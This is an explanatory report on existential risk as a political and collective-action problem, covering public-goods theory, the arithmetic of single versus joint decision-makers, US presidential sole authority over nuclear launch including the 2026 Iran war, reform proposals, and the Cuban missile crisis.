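# Politics, collective action and reckless decision-makers in existential risk

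## Why existential risk is a political problem

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual meaning in the early 2000s. A few such risks are natural, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, but researchers in the field worry more about human-made ones such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

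Under this definition, a war that killed most of humanity would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors' descendants eventually recovered, even after thousands of years. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley quote the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates. He puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next century at about 5%, and the chance that nuclear war destroys humanity's long-term potential at about 1 in 1,000. His figure for all existential risks together is 1 in 6. Nobody can check these judgements against a historical frequency, because none of these events has happened. The political problem is much the same whether or not humanity could recover from the war, since the same people would start it.

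People decide whether to launch missiles, approve experiments and release AI systems, so the size of existential risk depends partly on who may make these decisions, who can block them, and whether states can agree to hold back.

### Why countries pay too little for prevention

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom described reducing existential risk as a global public good, which benefits even countries that contribute nothing because they cannot be excluded. Most of the people who would benefit do not exist yet. For both reasons, one would expect markets and governments to provide less safety than everyone together would want.

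The economist Scott Barrett uses stargazing to explain free riding in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). One person's view of a meteor shower takes nothing from a neighbour's, and if a town dims its lights, everyone sees better whether or not they helped. Each person therefore has a reason to leave the dimming to others. Within a country, the state can compel people to contribute through taxes and sometimes conscription, and it prosecutes those who evade either. There is no world government to compel states in the same way. The United Nations cannot tax, and a country that dislikes a treaty can stay out of it. Barrett's example is the outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), which the Chinese authorities at first kept secret while the disease spread abroad. The international health rules of the time did not oblige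 them to report it, because those rules covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, applied this reasoning to extinction in a lecture of May 2026, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He starts from the standard way of adding up welfare over time:

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt

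Here u(c_t) is the welfare from consumption at time t, ρ is the rate at which the sum discounts later years, and E denotes an expected value. The unusual term is S_t, which equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A depression or an ordinary war lowers consumption for some years before it recovers. Extinction sets S_t to zero permanently, which removes all later welfare from the sum.

Leigh treats the probability of extinction as rising with the stock of dangerous capability and falling with the stock of defensive capacity. A company that adds to dangerous capability, for instance by building a more capable AI model, can sell the result. Anyone who adds to defensive capacity mostly protects rivals, foreigners and people not yet alive, and can charge few of them for it. Investment therefore skews towards dangerous capability even when everyone involved would prefer a safer mix.

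Governments could correct the imbalance, but their own incentives are poor. A minister who tightens control over dangerous pathogen sequences succeeds when nothing happens, which is hard to show to voters. Voters also gain little from studying the subject, since no single vote changes a global risk. Leigh notes that a house has about a 1 in 300 chance of catching fire in a given year, which insurers can use to work out a fair price. They have no comparable record of losses for extinction.

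Future people cannot vote, bargain or sue, which makes the neglect of existential risk worse but explains less of it than one might expect. Leigh cites the economist Charles Jones, who estimated how much it would be worth spending to reduce the existential risk from AI. In some versions of Jones's model, spending 1% of national income a year is justified even if future generations count for nothing, and in his baseline version the figure is above 8%. Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion by ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Using Ord's estimates, they calculate that an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. These estimates are uncertain, but their argument often requires only that the risks exceed some low value. If they are right,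 a government that cared only about its living citizens would still spend a good deal more than governments do now.

### Four kinds of public good

Some global public goods are much easier to supply than others. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett sorted them by whose effort counts. The table below follows the version of his scheme reproduced by AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the long-term effects of AI.

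| Type | Supply depends on | Example | Is an agreement hard to enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by one country or coalition | Deflecting an asteroid | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The country that does least | Eradicating a disease | Yes, unless countries need only coordinate |
| Aggregate effort | The total of all countries' efforts | Slowing climate change | Yes |
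| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Not using nuclear weapons | Yes |

Asteroid deflection is the easy case. If it costs less than it is worth to the country with the most to gain, that country does best to pay the whole bill itself, whatever the others do. A commentary in Resources concludes that, with 25 years' warning of a collision that would probably end the species, the money would certainly be found and only engineering could stand in the way. Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review Why Cooperate?*, is less optimistic about goods that one country could provide alone, because the leaders of each capable country would still prefer that another one paid. That seems a fair point about a satellite navigation system, but it is less plausible for an asteroid on a known course.

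A rich country cannot secure a weakest-link good alone, because one failed state can undo the work of all the others. Limiting climate change depends less on every country taking part, since a small country's emissions hardly matter, but each country bears the full cost of its own cuts and receives only a fraction of the benefit.

Mutual restraint matters most for weapons and dangerous technologies. It needs no common fund, but each country must be confident that others will also refrain. Countries often face a prisoners' dilemma, in which all of them do better if all refrain than if none does, but each would most like to stay unrestrained while the rest refrain. Two countries can sometimes solve this themselves. Barrett's Task Force chapter gives the hypothetical example of the United States and Canada agreeing to clean up the Great Lakes, each on condition that the other does so. If one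 cheats, the other gains by stopping too, so the threat to stop is believable and neither cheats. The threat is weaker with many parties, because those who abandon the agreement to punish one defector also lose the benefits of each other's cooperation. When the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, other countries went ahead without it.

Before enforcement becomes an issue, people must agree that an activity is bad, because otherwise restraint is not a public good. Barrett extended his scheme to bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement. Anomaly objected that many people have no informed opinion on either, and that later research might remove the dangers. The objection also applies to many other technologies. Nearly everyone fears nuclear war, but a government that expects great benefits from a new technology will see a proposed ban as a loss, and will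 not discuss terms until it accepts that the technology is dangerous.

Dealing with a single threat can also involve several types of good. In Barrett's analysis, knowing how to make a vaccine is a "single best effort" good, since one country's discovery can serve the world. He classes defence against a bioterrorist attack as a "weakest link" good, because a pathogen released anywhere endangers everyone. He expects countries to spend too little on preventing an attack and relatively more on limiting the damage at home, for instance by stockpiling vaccines.

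None of this requires anyone to behave foolishly. In *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe*, Barrett (2016) used simple game theory to identify circumstances in which rational players would guarantee a catastrophe they had a collective interest in avoiding. A second worry is that the players may not be rational.

### Village idiots with global range

Martin Rees, a former British Astronomer Royal and a founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, expressed this worry in a 2017 lecture, *The World in 2050 and Beyond*: "The global village will have its village idiots and they'll have global range." *Is humanity on the eve of destruction?* (Physics Today, 2006) reported an earlier version, in which he also said that "just one could be too many" and that the harm might come through error or terror.

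Rees was thinking mainly of skilled individuals and small groups with access to biotechnology or computer networks. He drew the contrast with older weapons again in Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026): others can detect a country building a nuclear weapon, but a lone person in a laboratory can create a pathogen. A head of government who can order a nuclear strike also has global reach, from the first day in office and without any technical skill.

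"Idiot" here describes how someone acts, not how intelligent they are. Rees warned that technical expertise does not guarantee balanced rationality, and a brilliant scientist or a shrewd politician can be an idiot in his sense. The term is too broad, however, because it groups together people who would need quite different restraints.

An error is a mistake made by someone who is trying to act well, such as an officer who believes a false radar warning after checking it as carefully as time allows. A reckless decision-maker runs a grave risk without weighing it properly, out of impulse, ignorance or overconfidence. For example, a leader might threaten war in a temper without considering how the other side will respond. A malevolent decision-maker intends the harm or is indifferent to it. Outsiders often cannot tell these apart, and the same person can shift from one to another under pressure.

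The distinction still affects which remedies might help. Better instruments and more time to think reduce error, but they do little for a reckless person, who would not use the time. Requiring someone else's agreement may help much more. Malevolence is the hardest to contain, because a person who means harm can plan around that requirement, hide their purpose and choose colleagues who will go along. Having more decision-makers creates a further problem, even if they are all careful and well-meaning. If any of them can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone, which is known as the unilateralist's curse.

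### One, many and joint decision-makers

A small calculation shows why the number of decision-makers and the checks on them matter so much. The inputs are invented, so only the structure of the calculation is informative.

Suppose one person has the power to give a catastrophic order, and each year there is a 1% chance that they give it. The chance of getting through fifty years safely is 0.99^50, or about 61%, which leaves a 39% chance of catastrophe.

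If nine people, the current number of nuclear-armed states, each had the same power and acted independently at the same rate, fifty years of safety would require 450 person-years without a catastrophic act. The chance of catastrophe would rise to 99%. If instead one person had the power but needed the consent of a second, who erred independently and just as rarely, both would have to err in the same year, a chance of 1 in 10,000. If the second person refused only half the time, the yearly risk would only halve.

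| Who decides | Chance in one year | Chance over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 1% | about 39% |
| Any one of nine people | about 8.6% | about 99% |
| Two people who must agree, each erring independently at 1% | 0.01% | about 0.5% |
| Two people who must agree, the second refusing half the time | 0.5% | about 22% |

The last two rows differ even though both describe the same formal rule, that two people must agree. The protection comes from the second person's willingness to refuse when the first is wrong, and a deputy who owes the job to the first person, or who is reading the same false alarm on the same screen, may not refuse. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan similarly argued, about guards at nuclear sites, that an extra safeguard adds safety only to the extent that it is independent of existing ones, and that more security forces can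 even reduce security.

The sums assume that the risks are constant and independent, which is unlikely. One leader's threat may provoke another's, and a post that is safe under one holder may be dangerous under the next. How much individual leaders change what their countries do is a question for statistical evidence. The 1% is also higher than most published figures for nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley cite an average of expert and forecaster estimates that puts the yearly chance of war between the United States and Russia at 0.38%, and another estimate of between 0.02% and 0.5% for wars that grow out of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. These figures include wars with causes other than one leader's recklessness. But at a constant 0.38% a year, the chance of war over fifty years is about 17%, so a risk that looks negligible over one term of office may not be over a lifetime.

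The two worries meet in this arithmetic. Agreements between states can limit how many people hold the dangerous power, and rules inside a state or a company can make it harder for any one of them to use it alone. Whether either has worked is a question about particular cases, from nuclear launch authority to advanced AI, and four questions make those cases comparable:

- Who could decide? The answer is the person or group able to bring the catastrophe about in practice, who may differ from the one the law names.
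- What checks existed? A check counts for as much as the readiness of somebody to refuse.
- What went wrong, or nearly did, and was it error, recklessness or malevolence?
- What did collective action change? In some cases the answer is very little.

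## The American president's sole authority over nuclear weapons

The president of the United States can order a nuclear strike without anyone's consent, a power that officials call sole authority. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither Congress nor the armed forces can overrule the order. The authority covers both retaliation and first use, meaning the use of nuclear weapons against an enemy that has not used them. It rests mostly on policy tradition and the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief, and it extends to a stockpile of nearly four thousand warheads.

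### How the power arose

Sole authority began as a restraint on the armed forces. *All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 history by Knight-Boyle for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how small a part President Harry Truman played in the order to bomb Hiroshima. Truman learned of the bomb project only on taking office in April 1945, when the army already planned to use the weapon on Japan. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, drafted the directive in July, and the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved it. The directive allowed the air force to drop further bombs as they became ready. Groves later described Truman's decision as one "not to upset the existing plans".

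On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready to drop after 17 or 18 August. The army chief of staff, George Marshall, wrote back by hand the same day: "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." Truman told his cabinet that the atomic bombing would stop. His commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, wrote in his diary that Truman said the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. Japan's offer to surrender, made early that morning, probably affected the timing.

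A 1946 law gave a civilian commission custody of the nuclear stockpile. Two years later, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defence Secretary James Forrestal argued that the military should have custody instead. President Truman refused, saying that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop a bomb. Nuclear weapons had no locks at the time, so whoever held one could detonate it. On 16 September 1948 the National Security Council adopted the conclusions of a policy paper, NSC-30, which left the decision to the president "when he considers such decision to be required". That sentence set no other condition and did not require the president to consult anyone.

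Allies tried to get a say in American nuclear use and mostly failed. Franklin Roosevelt promised Winston Churchill in 1943 that neither country would use the bomb against a third party without the other's consent. Harry Truman would not renew the promise, even after American bombers and bomb components began arriving in Britain in 1950. Dwight Eisenhower accepted a procedure for joint decisions with Britain in 1958, but only as circumstances allowed. In 1962 the United States promised to consult its NATO allies "if time permits".

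By then the reason for sole authority had changed. Truman had wanted to make nuclear use less likely, whereas Eisenhower, facing a Soviet Union with its own bombs, wanted to be sure the United States could respond quickly enough. In 1956 he allowed air-defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. By 1959 certain commanders could retaliate against a major attack if they could not reach the president in time. McGeorge Bundy, John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, warned in January 1961 that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Standing orders in force from 1957 to 1968 called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, regardless of which had attacked.

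Lyndon Johnson revised those orders in 1968, and the last of the advance permissions seems to have ended in 1992. For more than thirty years, more people could have started a nuclear war than the official doctrine suggested. Returning the decision to the president alone removed that danger, but it made the use of nuclear weapons depend on one person's judgement.

### From order to launch

The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes cases in which the military wakes up the president from cases in which the president wakes up the military. The whole system was designed around a surprise Soviet attack, which belongs to the former kind. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. Once detection, assessment and the launch itself have used up their share, some analysts estimate that the president would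 have less than ten minutes to decide. Knight-Boyle and the Congressional Research Service describe the sequence as follows:

1. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines and send the data to command centres in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon. Radars can identify the missiles about ten minutes after launch.
2. Officers bring increasingly senior people into an emergency call, and eventually the president. The others would normally include the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's most senior officer) and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. The president does not have to wait for them or take their advice.
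3. A military aide who follows the president everywhere carries the "football", a case containing communications equipment and a book of strike options. The president chooses one of these or, if time allows, asks for a new plan. Doing nothing until the missiles land is also an option.
4. The president proves his identity to the Pentagon's command centre with a code from a card nicknamed the "biscuit". This code does not unlock any weapon.
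5. The command centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the missiles. Sending it takes about a minute.
6. Launch crews compare the message with codes from their own safes. Land-based missiles could leave in as little as two minutes and submarine missiles in about fifteen. Nobody can recall or disarm them afterwards.

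When the president starts the process rather than responding to an incoming attack, there is no deadline. The order still has to pass through the command centre, which is the main point where someone could stop it. American service members must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. Under the law of armed conflict, a strike must be militarily necessary, distinguish soldiers from civilians and not cause disproportionate civilian harm. The officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command have access to the warning data, so they can judge whether the order is lawful.

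General Robert Kehler, who once led Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if he had received an unexplained order, he would have asked what was happening and why the president was raising nuclear weapons at all. He thought it theoretically possible but implausible that officers would simply comply. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, however, warns that the emphasis on speed may allow a president to "railroad" commanders into a first strike without apparent cause.

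Refusal further down the chain of command would achieve very little. Launch crews do not know why an order was given, and they presume that it is lawful. A squadron of fifty land-based missiles has five crews of two officers each. Any two crews can launch all fifty missiles, so the squadron can still fire if an attack kills the other three. To prevent a launch, at least four crews would have to refuse. Even if each crew independently had a 50% chance of refusing, which is surely far too high, the squadron would still launch about 81% of the time.

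Former officials worry more about a president who is already fighting a war than about one who suddenly decides to start one. Greg Weaver, who worked on nuclear strategy for the Joint Chiefs, told Knight-Boyle that there was not much protection against a president "being erratic in a war". During a war, the president can readily answer Kehler's questions and can more easily defend a strike as proportionate by claiming that it will prevent larger losses. Military lawyers will already have reviewed the prepared options, which may reassure an officer about the plan but does not settle whether this is the right occasion to use it.

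### Nixon, Schlesinger and Milley

No president is known to have ordered a nuclear strike since 1945. The evidence about checks on the president's authority comes from times when officials feared such an order, or when a president wanted foreigners to fear one.

In October 1969 Richard Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on a worldwide alert, including flights by nuclear-armed bombers. He hoped that Soviet leaders would notice and press North Vietnam to accept his terms for peace. Declassified military and White House records establish that the alert took place, and Scott Sagan and the historian Jeremi Suri used them to reconstruct it in 2003. The best-known explanation comes from the 1978 memoir of Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, who recalled Nixon describing a "Madman Theory" under which the North Vietnamese should believe that he might do anything to end the war. The alert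 fits that reasoning, but the phrase depends on Haldeman's memory.

Historians have found no concession that resulted from the alert. It was also risky, because the Soviet Union, then close to war with China, might have misread the American preparations, and because most of the officers who carried them out did not know their purpose. Nixon did not need the football or the biscuit to order the alert. A president can considerably raise the risk of nuclear war without ordering a launch, and the checks on launching do not apply to such actions. Another drawback of the madman idea is that the threat works only if others cannot tell whether the leader is bluffing, and the leader's own officers may be unable to tell either.

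By the summer of 1974 Nixon was drinking heavily and close to resignation. His defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told military officials to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on a nuclear order from the president. Knight-Boyle takes this from Schlesinger's 2014 New York Times obituary. No written instruction is known to exist, so it is hard to know exactly what Schlesinger said, to whom, or whether the officials would have complied.

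The actions of General Mark Milley, who chaired the Joint Chiefs at the end of Donald Trump's first term, are better documented. He telephoned his Chinese counterpart on 30 October 2020, and again on 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the Capitol, to assure him that the United States was not about to attack China. He also reviewed the launch procedure with officers involved in it and told them to include him if an order came. In September 2021 he defended these actions in testimony to Congress and submitted a memorandum on his role. The Congressional Research Service reports that he placed himself in the "chain of communication" but outside the "chain of command". He said the chairman would help to authenticate an order and make sure that the president was "fully informed", but he did not claim a right to block an order.

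Nobody in the chain had a legal duty to wait for Schlesinger or Milley. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman have argued that relying on military disobedience without clear legal backing is unreliable and constitutionally harmful. Such disobedience is also an awkward remedy because the system exists partly to stop soldiers from making nuclear decisions on their own. Since neither president gave an order, nobody knows whether either precaution would have worked.

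### The Iran war of 2026

On 28 February 2026, during Trump's second term, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. On 7 April Trump posted that "a whole civilization will die tonight, never to be brought back again" unless by 8 p.m. Iran accepted his terms, which included reopening the Strait of Hormuz. The sentence does not mention nuclear weapons. Hours later, after Pakistan mediated, he suspended the bombing for two weeks. NewsGhana's *Trump Rules Out Nuclear Weapons in Iran War, Citing Conventional Gains* (2026) contrasts this post with his answer to a reporter on 23 April. He said that he would not use a nuclear weapon, that conventional bombing had made one unnecessary, and that nobody should ever be allowed to use one.

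In *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, Slovic and McDermott (2026) argued in May that Trump shows many of the psychological characteristics that could lead to an indefensible use of nuclear weapons. They made this assessment from a distance, so it is hard to test. Disarmament campaigners have since compiled a longer list of Trump's threats, which Common Dreams reproduces in *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran*. The threat that comes closest to naming nuclear weapons is from 8 June, when they quote Trump as saying that the United States had "the ultimate alternative, hopefully never to be used again".

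Congress tried to end the war. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president must obtain authorisation from Congress within 60 days of sending forces into hostilities. On 1 May Trump claimed the deadline did not apply because hostilities had "terminated", as PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026) reported. The House voted on 3 June to direct him to withdraw American forces from the conflict. The Senate agreed on 23 June by 50 votes to 48, with four Republicans in favour.

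The vote had little legal effect because Congress passed a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. A joint resolution does, and the president can veto it, as Trump did with joint resolutions on Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020. Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, called June's measure the first since 1973 in which both chambers directed a president to withdraw forces, but this is true only of concurrent resolutions. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against congressional measures that bypass the president's signature, as East Idaho News' *US Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over war in Iran* (2026) explains. The House sponsor, Gregory Meeks, still insisted that the resolution was binding. Scott Anderson of the Brookings Institution expected the administration to ignore it, and told Geo News, in *US Senate votes to halt Iran war in challenge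 to Trump* (2026), that it was unclear who could sue to enforce it.

A binding resolution might have given officers clearer legal grounds for refusing a nuclear order against Iran. It would not have changed the launch procedure or limited first use in any other war.

The ceasefire broke down in July. On 15 October an interviewer asked Trump about reports that he was considering a very large conventional bomb. He replied that he would not use nuclear weapons against Iran: "We don't have to. We're the greatest nuclear power in the world" (Israel National News, *Trump rules out nuclear strike on Iran*). This was at least his third such denial. Nicastro (2026), in *Iran War Day 186*, reported another around the start of September. The denials reduced the immediate worry but did not limit what he could order later. On 18 November, responding to a report that Iran might attack American officials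 with a chemical weapon or a radioactive "dirty bomb", he said, "If it does happen, we wipe them out" (JNS, *Trump vows to destroy Iran if it uses chemical weapons*, 2026). Again he did not specify a weapon. There is no public evidence that he has ordered or prepared a nuclear strike.

The Senate rejected another war-powers measure by 51 votes to 48 on 19 November, even though Republicans had just lost both chambers in elections. Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for those losses. Weiss (2026), in *Senate rejects measure restricting Trump's authority to launch further Iran strikes*, expected Democrats to have the votes for similar restrictions once they take control in January. They would still need two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. In early December the United States was blockading Iranian ports, Iran was keeping the Strait of Hormuz closed, and the two countries had no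 agreement. Trump had not ordered new strikes and planned to wait until the new year to decide what to do, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Says New Israeli Strikes on Iran 'Would Certainly Make Sense'*.

### Proposals to limit the power

In a poll published in 2023, 61% of Americans said they were uncomfortable with sole authority. Members of Congress and outside experts have proposed several changes, which differ in how they treat retaliation.

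| Proposal | What it would require | Effect on retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act (2017 text) | A declaration of war that expressly authorises the strike | None after a nuclear attack |
| Nuclear First-Strike Security Act (2025) | The defence secretary certifies to Congress that a first-strike order is valid and lawful | None |
| Betts and Waxman's plan (2017) | The defence secretary certifies that the order is valid, and the attorney general that it is legal | None under enemy attack |
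| William Perry and Tom Collina's plan (2021) | Land-based missiles come off alert, and the option to launch on warning ends | Slower |

Another bill would require only that the defence secretary notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order when Congress has not declared war. None of the current bills has become law. As early as 1972, Senator William Fulbright proposed that the first use of nuclear weapons require Congress's prior approval, but the Senate rejected the proposal.

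Almost nobody wants Congress to vote while missiles are in the air. The dispute about retaliation is over whether the president should be able to launch on warning, before any missile has landed. Perry, a former defence secretary, and Collina argue that deterrence does not require immediate retaliation, and that giving up the option would prevent a war over a false alarm. American submarines at sea would probably survive an attack, so the president could wait and still retaliate. Blair, who had served on a missile crew during the Cold War, also wanted to end launch on warning. *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) calls for a command system that could survive an attack, so that retaliation would not depend on speed.

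Weaver objects that if both sides took their missiles off alert, each would race to restore them in a crisis, and the one that finished first would be tempted to strike. He adds that the guidance systems of American land-based missiles often fail when crews switch them back on. Other defenders of the present system point out that the president can already choose to wait, and that advisers would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous data for an all-out attack. Advisers probably would not make that mistake on an ordinary day, but the argument is less convincing during a war, when everyone expects an attack.

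The need for speed is a much weaker argument against limits on first use than against limits on retaliation, because the president chooses when to strike first. The remaining objections concern deterrence, the difficulty of defining first use, and democratic control. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and it relies on this ambiguity to discourage attacks on itself and its allies. An enemy who knew that Congress had to vote might take the threat less seriously. Requiring two officials to certify the order would weaken deterrence less, since no enemy could count on them to refuse.

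It is also hard to distinguish first use from self-defence. Under the 2017 bill, a strike counts as first use if the president has not determined that the enemy launched a nuclear strike first, so the president would decide whether the restriction applied. A president who believed a false warning, or lied about one, would remain free to act. Under the certification plans, by contrast, Knight-Boyle fears that officials would lose time arguing over whether an attack was under way.

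Defenders of sole authority also ask why an unelected official should be able to overrule an elected president. This is a real difficulty, but not for a vote in Congress, whose members are elected. Requiring the defence secretary's signature raises a more practical worry, because the president appoints the secretary and can dismiss one who refuses. But dismissing the secretary takes time and alerts other people, which a direct call to the command centre might not.

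It is unsettled whether the Constitution lets Congress limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons. Mulligan (2017), in *Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons*, knew of no case in which a court had struck down an act of Congress for intruding on an exclusive presidential power over military operations. Courts usually avoid such disputes. Opponents of such limits compare choosing a weapon to choosing which hill a unit should hold, a battlefield decision that many scholars think belongs to the president alone. Supporters answer that if Congress may decide whether a weapon exists, it may also set terms for its use.

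Presidential power is weakest when Congress has passed a law against the action, and especially well established when the country is under attack. Limits on first use are therefore easier to defend than limits on retaliation. But the 2017 bill would have barred a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on the United States, which might exceed Congress's powers. A duty to consult cabinet members could also face the objection that it undermines the president's position as commander in chief.

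Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best available system while nuclear weapons exist, and that only abolishing them would remove the danger. That seems right about retaliation but too pessimistic about first use. One of her main objections to a second decision-maker is that this person might be dead or out of reach during an attack, but Betts and Waxman's proposal exempts that situation. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, similarly thinks that reform of retaliation is unlikely but that restraint on a first strike is possible.

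### How other nuclear states divide the decision

*NC3 Decision Making* (2019), by the historian Alex Wellerstein, examines how concentrated the power to order a nuclear strike should be across all nine nuclear-armed states. Formal arrangements vary a good deal. India announced in 2003 that only a political council chaired by the prime minister may authorise a nuclear strike. A council offers some protection if its members are willing to disagree with the chair. India also has a no-first-use policy, though it reserves the right to respond with nuclear weapons to a biological or chemical attack.

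Britain leaves the decision to the prime minister, who can lose office in a day if the governing party withdraws its support. Each new prime minister also writes sealed letters telling the commanders of the missile submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters serve partly the same purpose as Eisenhower's advance permissions.

North Korea is a personalist regime, in which one person controls policy and appointments unchecked by the party or army. A 2022 law gives its leader, Kim Jong Un, full command of the nuclear forces. It also provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system, much as American standing orders did until 1968.

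## The Cuban missile crisis of 1962

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. For the next thirteen days, the United States and the Soviet Union were probably closer to nuclear war than at any time before or since. The United States had about 27,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 3,000, according to Bernstein's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*. President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, could each have started a war, and so could several officers far below them, often without either leader's knowledge.

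### Khrushchev's gamble and Kennedy's choice

Khrushchev decided in May 1962 to send nuclear missiles to Cuba in secret. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had organised a failed invasion of the island at the Bay of Pigs a year earlier, and Khrushchev feared another. The United States already had missiles in Turkey and Italy, and he expected Americans to tolerate missiles nearby as he had. *Memorandum on Deployment of Soviet Forces to Cuba* (Malinovsky and Zakharov, 1962) proposed sending a division with 24 launchers for medium-range missiles and other launchers for longer-range ones. The Presidium, the ruling committee of the Communist Party, approved the plan in June. Its members could have refused, but only Anastas Mikoyan is known to have raised serious doubts, and he gave way.

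The planning was poor. *Blundering on the brink*, by Radchenko and Zubok, describes how the general in charge of the missile division flew over Cuba in July and realised that it had too few palm trees to hide his missiles. It calls the scheme "a remarkably poorly thought-through gamble", a phrase the Wilson Center quotes in its introduction to Soviet military files released in 2022. Khrushchev was reckless rather than malevolent, since he wanted to prevent an attack on an ally.

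Kennedy learned of the missiles on 16 October and told his advisers that day, "Last month I should have said we don't care." He had declared in September that the United States would not accept such weapons in Cuba, and he thought that doing nothing after that warning would increase the risks.

The advisers, known as the ExComm, met in secret, and Kennedy recorded many of the discussions. On the first day most of them favoured an air strike, and Kennedy said the United States was certainly going to take out the missiles. He changed his mind over the next few days. The air force could not promise to destroy every missile, and his brother Robert, the attorney general, disliked the resemblance to Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor. On 19 October the Joint Chiefs of Staff urged him to attack anyway. General Curtis LeMay, head of the air force, said a blockade would be almost as bad as the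 appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Kennedy chose the blockade and announced it on 22 October, calling it a "quarantine" because a blockade is an act of war.

Kennedy alone could decide whether to attack or wait. His advisers could argue with him but not stop him. Khrushchev then had to decide whether his ships would challenge the US blockade, and those carrying more missiles turned back.

### Castro's letter and the lost U-2

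The Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, had no control over the nuclear weapons in Cuba, but he had some influence over the people who did. On 26 October he wrote to Khrushchev that if the Americans invaded Cuba to occupy it, "that would be the moment to eliminate this danger forever", in the translation published by the JFK Library. Khrushchev took this as a proposal for a nuclear first strike, which alarmed him and probably made him keener to settle.

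That evening Castro also persuaded Soviet generals in Cuba to switch on their air-defence radars. The National Security Archive (2008), a research institute that collects declassified documents, reconstructed what followed from new findings by the journalist Michael Dobbs. An American listening ship detected the radars soon after midnight. The air force nevertheless sent Major Rudolf Anderson over eastern Cuba in a high-altitude U-2 spy plane on 27 October. He flew over Soviet troops who were moving nuclear cruise missiles to within 15 miles of the American naval base at Guantanamo.

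General Leonid Garbuz, the deputy commander of Soviet forces in Cuba, thought Anderson's photographs must not reach the Pentagon. He and General Stepan Grechko, who ran the air defences, could not find their commander, Issa Pliyev, or contact Moscow in time. Pliyev had asked Moscow more than once for permission to shoot down spy planes and received no answer. According to Garbuz, Grechko said, "Well, let's take responsibility ourselves." The two generals then had Anderson's plane shot down with a missile, which killed him.

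The next day Malinovsky (1962) told Pliyev, code-named PAVLOV, that the decision to shoot down the U-2 was "too hasty", in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*. This was a mild rebuke for an act that could have started a war. Earlier in the week, Kennedy's advisers had agreed to bomb the missile battery responsible if the Soviets shot down a U-2. Kennedy held back, although the Joint Chiefs were recommending a full air strike and then an invasion.

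Another U-2 strayed over Siberia on the same day after its pilot, Charles Maultsby, got lost near the North Pole. Blanton describes in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn’t What It Used to Be* how American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off from Alaska to protect him. Kennedy commented that there is "always some SOB who doesn't get the word".

### The trade over missiles in Turkey

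Khrushchev offered on 26 October to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly added a demand that the Americans withdraw their Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Most of the ExComm opposed this trade because it would look like abandoning an ally. Kennedy thought most people would see it as fair and would not understand a war fought to avoid it.

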